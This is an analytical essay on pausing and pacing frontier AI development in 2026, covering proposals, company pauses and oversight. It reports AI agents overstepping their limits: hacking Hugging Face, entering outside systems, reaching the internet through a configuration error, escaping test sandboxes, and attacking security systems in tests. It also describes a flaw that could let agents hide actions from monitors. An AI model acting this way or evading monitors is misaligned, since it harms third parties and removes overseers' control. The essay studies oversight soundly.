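In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to make a safety case before continuing frontier training. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because work stops unless the developer can show that it is safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, but these researchers think the foundations of safety cases in frontier AI need rethinking.

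*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the safety case from deployment to development, which includes designing, training and fine-tuning a system. A safety case is harder to make before training, because the system doesn't exist yet and the developer has to argue from tests of an earlier one.

Suppose a developer wants to train a more capable agent. In its safety case, the developer might claim that the agent can't reach outside computers, that thieves can't copy it, and that a monitor will detect any escape attempt. To support the last claim, the developer plants 300 escape attempts by the previous model, and the monitor catches them all. By the rule of three, the monitor could still be missing up to 1% of such attempts. The new model may also try methods that the previous one didn't use, and the 300 tests don't show whether the monitor would catch those.

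In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published a fuller proposal. They wanted industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. The safeguards for the first threshold would centre on whether people can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

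To measure capability, OpenAI suggested using perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads *N* tokens and had given the ones that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Then:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens in a text, their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model would have a lower perplexity. Developers can measure perplexity throughout training, so in principle they could stop a run when it reaches an agreed value.

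According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Two models that each give a passage a probability of 1/4,096 predict it equally well, but a model that divides the passage into six tokens has a perplexity of 4, and one that divides it into four has a perplexity of 8. Measuring per character would fix this, though the companies would still need to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

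Pachocki also accepts that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This is a more serious problem, because a developer could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable. The 2023 pause letter had a similar gap.

Common thresholds would reduce the profit a developer loses by holding back, because every developer would bear the cost of meeting them. OpenAI made this argument and pointed to the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The proposal does much less about hidden progress. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity scores, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits, what governments would do, or what would happen to a developer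 that ignored the limits.

### A request from employees

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI.

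The statement calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would need. This is more modest than a call to slow down, which is how people often describe it. The statement doesn't specify when to use these tools or who would decide. A person could sign it while thinking that the time to slow down had not come, or might never come.

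John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it helps establish common knowledge, meaning that people know something and also know that the others know it. This could help if the developers are in a coordination game. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

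The signatures show that leaders of several rival companies share the worry. They are little evidence of how common it is among other employees, because those who disagreed had nothing to sign. The signatories' comments are also personal and don't commit their employers to anything.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September by proposing a plan with three steps:

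1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives a team of outsiders the kind of access its employees have, so they can check whether it follows its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

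Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

Altman's response fits Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on the others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how hiring can create this pressure. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in it. If careful companies attract better staff, that benefit makes up for what they lose through some of their restraint. Amodei admits that the leading company exerts the most pressure of this kind, and that staying in the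 lead also speeds up the field.

By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object publicly to any redaction. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval before publishing.

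In its first results from this kind of access, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the increase came from AI's help, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Rivals had no reliable way to learn this before. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress, such information makes pacing easier to sustain.

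*Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, in Diario TI, says that Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence from publication for commercial reasons. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that the companies have not delivered the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to hide. The evidence that best shows how fast a company is moving may also be what a competitor would most like to copy. The companies also choose their own evaluators, who may hesitate to offend them. A public body that chose the evaluators and received the unredacted evidence would do much to solve both problems.

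Elon Musk supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. That would protect people from misuse but also hide progress for longer, so Musk's version of pacing would need evaluators even more than Amodei's does.

### Antitrust law and a standards body

Amodei's second step raises a problem under American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. A deal between Anthropic and OpenAI to improve their models more slowly could look very much like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support.

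A joint slowdown is legally suspect for good reason. Like a cartel, it works only if its members can detect cheating and punish it. Customers would wait longer for better products and might pay more for existing ones. A company that only wanted to protect its profits could argue for slowing down in the same words as one that feared a catastrophe.

Antitrust law doesn't prevent every kind of restraint. A company can slow down on its own and say so publicly. Competitors in many industries also write safety standards together, which is easier to defend than an agreement on how fast to innovate. Congress could permit narrow agreements supervised by an agency, or impose the limits itself so that companies don't need an agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to pursue voluntary standards alongside laws because legislation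 takes time.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body. He has also long pointed to two institutions from nuclear physics as models: CERN, the laboratory near Geneva that many countries share, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for secret weapons work. Inspectors would make it harder to hide progress, and a shared laboratory would reduce lost profit because nobody would lose the results to a rival. A body that only wrote standards would do neither, but it could still help developers agree about the danger.

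### Rivals abroad

Any slowdown among American companies gives Chinese ones time to catch up. In response, Amodei proposes limiting China's progress through measures such as restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against the theft of models. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead, unless Chinese developers slowed down as well. So American companies could slow down briefly without any agreement and stay ahead, but not for the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

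They would need his third step for that, and it conflicts with the export controls. He is asking China to cooperate on safety while the United States tries to keep it behind. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American hegemony. This reaction was predictable, and it doesn't mean China would refuse every agreement. Two countries that distrust each other can still both want to avoid losing control of AI. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which may help in an emergency but doesn't let either country see how fast the other is advancing.

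### The White House accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown, but on 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it, and a committee of independent directors oversees all of this and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

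None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord has no capability threshold that would trigger a pause. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. It sets no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. The auditors report to the company's own directors, so rivals may learn nothing from them. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the accord or not joining it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

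The accord may be more useful as a first draft. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reports that the signatories agreed to meet to develop common standards and acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the steps into law. Companies that have already paid for auditors have less reason to oppose a law requiring audits, and some reason to want their competitors to pay as well.

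### A legal speed limit

Two months later Amodei asked for such a law. He argued that self-regulation was not enough, because a single company that didn't comply could endanger the public. His proposals would apply only to frontier companies. Anthropic has taken voluntary steps in the same direction, which he presents as experiments, not permanent commitments:

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic had done by early December 2026 |
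|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and reports of serious incidents | Published risk reports |
| Testing and audits | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power for regulators to block release, training or internal use | Worked with METR and with British and American government testers |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Gave METR such access, with exceptions |
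| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model may help to build its successors | Adopted a 14-day wait |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety | Delayed its next model's initial training by at least six weeks |

Regulators with the power to block a model would deal with the problem of lost profit much better than any voluntary promise, because they can change developers' incentives. The law would also cover internal use, where progress is easiest to hide. But Amodei leaves the values of the capability thresholds to a qualified agency, which would then face the measurement problem that OpenAI has not solved.

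The waiting period is the most original of the five. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from growing out of control. Suppose a company's current model takes 160 days to build a successor, and each new model does research twice as fast as its predecessor. During a new model's waiting period, the company continues with the newest model it is allowed to use.

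| New model | Finished with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 160 | Day 160 | Day 160 |
| Second | Day 240 | Day 247 | Day 270 |
| Third | Day 280 | Day 294 | Day 340 |
| Fourth | Day 300 | Day 321 | Day 380 |
| Fifth | Day 310 | Day 338 | Day 410 |

The 60-day wait delays the fifth model by 100 days, and the 14-day wait delays it by 28. Both give people time to study each model before it helps build others, but development still accelerates. With a 60-day wait, the fourth model arrives only 40 days after the third, before the company is allowed to use the third for research. So the agency's power to lengthen the wait would matter more than the initial number of days. The agency would also need to stop companies from avoiding the rule by splitting one large improvement into several small ones. The example leaves out limited computing power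 and slow experiments, which would also slow progress.

thezvi supports most of the proposals but doubts that reports and audits will have any force. He expects that a company could satisfy the wording of a risk-report requirement while ignoring its purpose, and notes that Anthropic already writes one document for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. This is a fair criticism of the first principle. It applies less to the second, if a regulator can actually block a model.

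The opposite worry is that the regulator would have too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks that if only well-funded companies could follow the rules, the current leaders would be able to write them and keep newcomers out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

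Exempting smaller companies partly addresses this, because a start-up would face no new rules until it reached the frontier. By then, its legal costs would be small compared with its spending on computing power. But a limit on speed could still protect the leaders. If every company at the frontier has to advance at the same rate, today's ranking may last much longer than in open competition. Capability thresholds are fairer in this respect than an agreed pace. A company that is behind can go as fast as it likes until it reaches a threshold, and by then others may have published ways to meet the safety requirement.

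Some critics read Amodei's September essay as marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. That explanation fits the second essay less well, because it appeared eleven days after the shares began trading. The company's lobbying is better evidence of its intentions. Amodei now says that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. But Diario TI reports that a draft bill from Anthropic, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI says the company is pushing for minimal oversight. Anthropic may have changed its position between October and the end of November. If so, its lobbyists should now be asking for a federal law that lets states go further.

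## What companies did when they slowed down or pressed on

A company can announce a pause that stops very little, so it helps to ask the same questions about every case: what prompted the decision, what stopped, what continued, for how long, who outside the company checked, and what rivals did meanwhile. Biologists faced a similar decision in 1974, as did OpenAI in 2019, and both cases are old enough to judge.

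### The biologists' moratorium

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different organisms. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other copied DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours. As far as anyone knew, the work had not harmed anybody. Berg had already put off his own experiment with a monkey tumour virus after other scientists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped.

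In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with a system that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and kept a few off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, issued similar guidelines in 1976. Berg later wrote that all scientists had observed the moratorium. He was not a neutral witness, but his claim is plausible because biologists get credit by publishing, and anyone who had broken the moratorium would have struggled to publish the result.

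Most of the reasons the biologists' pause held don't apply to frontier AI. The request was narrow and had an end in sight, so biologists could do other work in the meantime. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of them depended on public grants. The experimenters would probably have been the first people infected by anything dangerous, so they bore some of the risk. There was also little money in the technique yet. Genentech, the first company built on it, opened in 1976.

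At least one laboratory broke the resulting rules once a valuable prize was at stake. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was competing to copy the insulin gene and used a plasmid (a loop of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. This was a single, harmless lapse, but it is what we would expect if the argument about racing is right.

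### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version less than a tenth the size. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI delayed only the release, and went on to build GPT-3.

OpenAI used the time to let outsiders study GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers thought the full model's text was only slightly more credible than text from the next-largest version. A group at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

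This could mean that the caution worked or that the danger had been small. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young researchers from Brown University, released their own version of the full model, which they said had cost about $50,000 in computing. Anyone who wanted a model like GPT-2 for propaganda could then have had one, but no wave of misuse followed that autumn, so OpenAI had probably overestimated the immediate danger. The release also shows how little time a company can gain by holding back alone, since OpenAI had withheld the full model for only about six months when someone else released an equivalent.

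### Less time for testing

By 2025, reports described companies going faster. In April the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its latest models for dangerous abilities, compared with months for earlier models. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter testing time. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing.

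OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can save weeks without any loss of quality, since a computer can repeat thousands of old tests overnight. But automated tests check only for what their designers have already thought of, so they are likely to miss an ability that human testers find only after two months.

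The sources were anonymous, but METR wrote on the record that same month that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time, and that more effort would probably have brought out greater abilities. The *Washington Post* had reported in 2024 that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

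*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The scores were based on what the companies had disclosed, so a careless company that disclosed a lot might score higher than a careful one that disclosed little. OpenAI's high score is therefore compatible with the reports of rushed testing.

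### The pauses of 2026

The 2026 cases go the other way, at least in part. Most of the details in this table come from the companies themselves.

| Case | Prompt | What stopped | What went on | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos | Its ability to attack computer systems | General release | Use by selected organisations | About February to June |
| OpenAI, summer | The attack on Hugging Face, and Astra's cyber abilities | Some reinforcement learning, including the largest planned run | Smaller runs, other research, products | Two weeks for most of it; the largest run until 28 August |
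| Anthropic, summer | Models entering outside systems during tests | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and riskier training environments | Other training | Several weeks, and longer for some environments |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reaching the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Products already on sale | 11 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | Release | Sale of GPT-6 Astra, and release of GPT-6.1 Sol | No release reported by late November |
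| Meta, Muse | Safety and security concerns | Launch of a model | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, winter | A higher safety standard, by its own account | Initial training of its next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, until January |

The first case was Mythos, a model that Anthropic said in early April it would not release publicly because of what it could do to computer systems. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. Amodei later claimed on X that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts.

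Holding models back also caused problems for cyber defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that Anthropic suspended its latest models in June, after opening Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, didn't think Mythos necessarily needed restricting yet, because much work remains between understanding a weakness and using it in an attack.

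### OpenAI's summer

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then resumed the work piece by piece. For two weeks, it also stopped using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, on its latest models intended for release.

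A second reason for caution came from a test. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI later confirmed that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

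When OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Two days later it began to release GPT-6 Astra, but limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

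The pause led OpenAI to expand its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above the level of its Sol model use tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the flag was a false alarm.

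OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the model use it covers. With a fixed number of chips, a company would get 1/1.2, or about 83%, as much of that work done, equivalent to stopping it for two months every year. Unless OpenAI buys more chips, the permanent safeguards could therefore slow this part of its research more than the two-week pause did.

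To justify going ahead, OpenAI reported tests in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of one set of tests, and Astra in none. This is a large improvement if it carries over to real use, but OpenAI ran the tests itself. It also credited Astra's better behaviour to several long-running research projects, so two weeks without training can't have been the main cause.

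### Anthropic's summer

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had got into outside organisations' systems during three badly configured security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company then stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks, it also paused the reinforcement-learning environments it considered riskier.

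By 31 August most of this training had resumed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said that some high-risk environments were still awaiting manual review, and others an improved monitoring program. News reports differed on whether the outside evaluations had restarted. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic was lifting that pause, while Gizmodo found no date for lifting it in the same Anthropic post.

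Pausing outside evaluations protected other organisations, because the incidents had happened during these tests. But outsiders also use the tests to find out how dangerous a model is, so a company that paused them and kept training would know less about what it was building.

### OpenAI's September pause and a shelved model

OpenAI paused again less than three weeks after it began releasing Astra. News reports differ on why. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) links it to a research model that used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

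The dates fit the second account better. Training restarted on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI saying the pause had begun 11 days earlier. That puts the start on 20 September, five days before the disclosure about government websites. OpenAI may have stopped some work on the 20th and widened the pause later.

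OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some succeeded, finding unknown flaws in open-source software, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found before restarting, and said it had not discovered any route out that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. This is probably the best evidence from 2026 that a pause can be useful, because without it OpenAI would have been training frontier models in an environment with those flaws. The escapes are also a reason to doubt OpenAI's restart of its largest run in August, which came after it had strengthened the same defences.

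At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, because it had done worse in safety tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model yet, so a newer model is not necessarily better behaved. OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, so it still had a new model to sell.

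Meta's case is the hardest to assess. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Companies have always delayed products that weren't ready, and we can't tell from a short public remark whether this delay was restraint or more of the same.

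### Anthropic's winter delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of development, a language model learns from an enormous body of text. He said the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the finished model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

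Anthropic reassigned staff as well as delaying its next model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. Some of these were senior team leaders. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, but we can't tell whether that number is reassuring without knowing how serious the problems were. The transfers were a real sacrifice, because most of the employees already moved had been making the models more capable.

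UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed full internal use of one frontier model and recently suspended general releases of new ones. The suspension can't have been in place long when Amodei wrote, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, according to Tech Trenches.

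Anthropic had already told investors, in the October prospectus for its share sale, that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to guard against theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports the company's warning that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. The delay is probably the same one Amodei's essay mentions, though the essay gives alignment as a reason as well as theft. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented the same fact to investors as a risk and then to everyone else as safety leadership. Both descriptions can be true, since a responsible decision may well cost shareholders money.

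Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that investors didn't think the delay would be costly, but concedes that a stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

### Whether it took an incident

Companies sometimes held back a release without waiting for something to go wrong. OpenAI held back GPT-2 as a precaution, Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because of what it could do, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests. Companies stopped training without an incident much less often. The attack on Hugging Face, the break-ins during Anthropic's tests and the September escape each came before a halt in training. OpenAI paused some Astra work on 7 August because of a test result, but it was already dealing with the Hugging Face attack.

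Anthropic's winter delay is the main exception. Even if no incident directly caused it, Anthropic might not have raised its standard without the events of the summer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes a source who said the Hugging Face attack had started a broader shift in how AI labs thought about scaling safely.

Companies may also have reacted late because their tests gave no warning. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as the incidents later showed. An if-then commitment can't prompt restraint if the test that should trigger it misses the danger. This weakens Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out, or why it would then stop.

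### How much stopped

Every pause was partial. That can be reasonable, because a company that stops only its dangerous work loses less and can pause more often. The biologists also stopped only some of their experiments. OpenAI's September pause came closest to a full stop, because it covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's frontier models, but it was also one of the shortest.

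A partial pause is less effective if the work that continues can replace the work that stops. OpenAI's RLSlow is an earlier example. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's smaller-scale research will make up some, but by no means all, of the winter delay. A large training run also goes better after six more weeks of small experiments, so the next model may arrive less than six weeks late or be better than it would have been.

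### Who could check

Outsiders have verified the dangers much better than they have verified the pauses. Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it, and METR investigated how the agents had behaved. Axios reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its own tests, most of them by Mythos 5. But nobody outside OpenAI appears to have confirmed what it switched off in August, or for how long.

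In October, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them that it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

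In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining before its winter delay and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages anyway. If so, the delay would do little to slow its work. Another reader thought an employee would expose a fake delay. That seems likely if Anthropic lied outright, but less likely if its schedule was always flexible.

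The prospectus is better evidence because a company can face legal action for misleading investors in one. For this reason, even Tech Trenches, which harshly criticizes the delay, believes that Anthropic postponed something. But it points out that no outsider saw the original November date and that Anthropic decides when its security is good enough. METR, which now has staff inside the company, could check both if Anthropic showed it the training schedule.

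### What rivals did meanwhile

The companies learned about each other's pauses too late to respond to them. OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after it had ended. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as diverging. Two weeks later, it emerged that Anthropic had also paused some training that summer. The two companies had quite possibly paused at the same time, while each appeared to be pausing alone or not at all.

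The September pause was even harder to follow. OpenAI says it began on 20 September, but the public didn't hear about it until the 25th. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in between, on the 22nd. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but didn't disclose this until 23 October. For those 22 days, twice as long as the pause, a rival relying on public statements would have thought OpenAI was still paused.

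In *Racing to Ruin*, firms are less willing to stop first when news travels slowly, even though any stop is permanent. A pause of 11 days can end before a rival has decided how to respond. Companies that want their pauses to encourage others will have to announce them on the first day and announce the restart just as promptly.

No company has clearly matched another's pause. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published its proposal for industry-wide limits, which concerned future rules, not its current training. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down in the summer of 2026, but each had its own incidents to deal with, so the overlap doesn't show that one was following the other.

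RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose a company thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it builds the most powerful AI first, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. By its own estimate, stopping for good would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 points, so pressing on is the responsible choice.

With the same numbers, a short delay is much easier to justify. Suppose the company is certain to be first if it doesn't delay, and that a six-week delay would give a rival a 10% chance of overtaking it. If *s* is the chance that things go well when the company is still first after the delay, the overall chance is 0.9*s* + 0.1 × 0.6. This exceeds the 80% chance without a delay whenever *s* is above 82.2%. So the delay is worthwhile if it improves the company's own chance of getting things right by just over two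 points. If the rival delays for as long, and neither is more likely to be overtaken, any improvement is enough.

The 60% is the weak point, because OpenAI could use the same reasoning with the names reversed. But even a company that thinks this badly of its rivals has little reason to refuse a short delay that makes its own model safer. A delay also sets a company back less against a rival that has just lost time, as OpenAI had that autumn.
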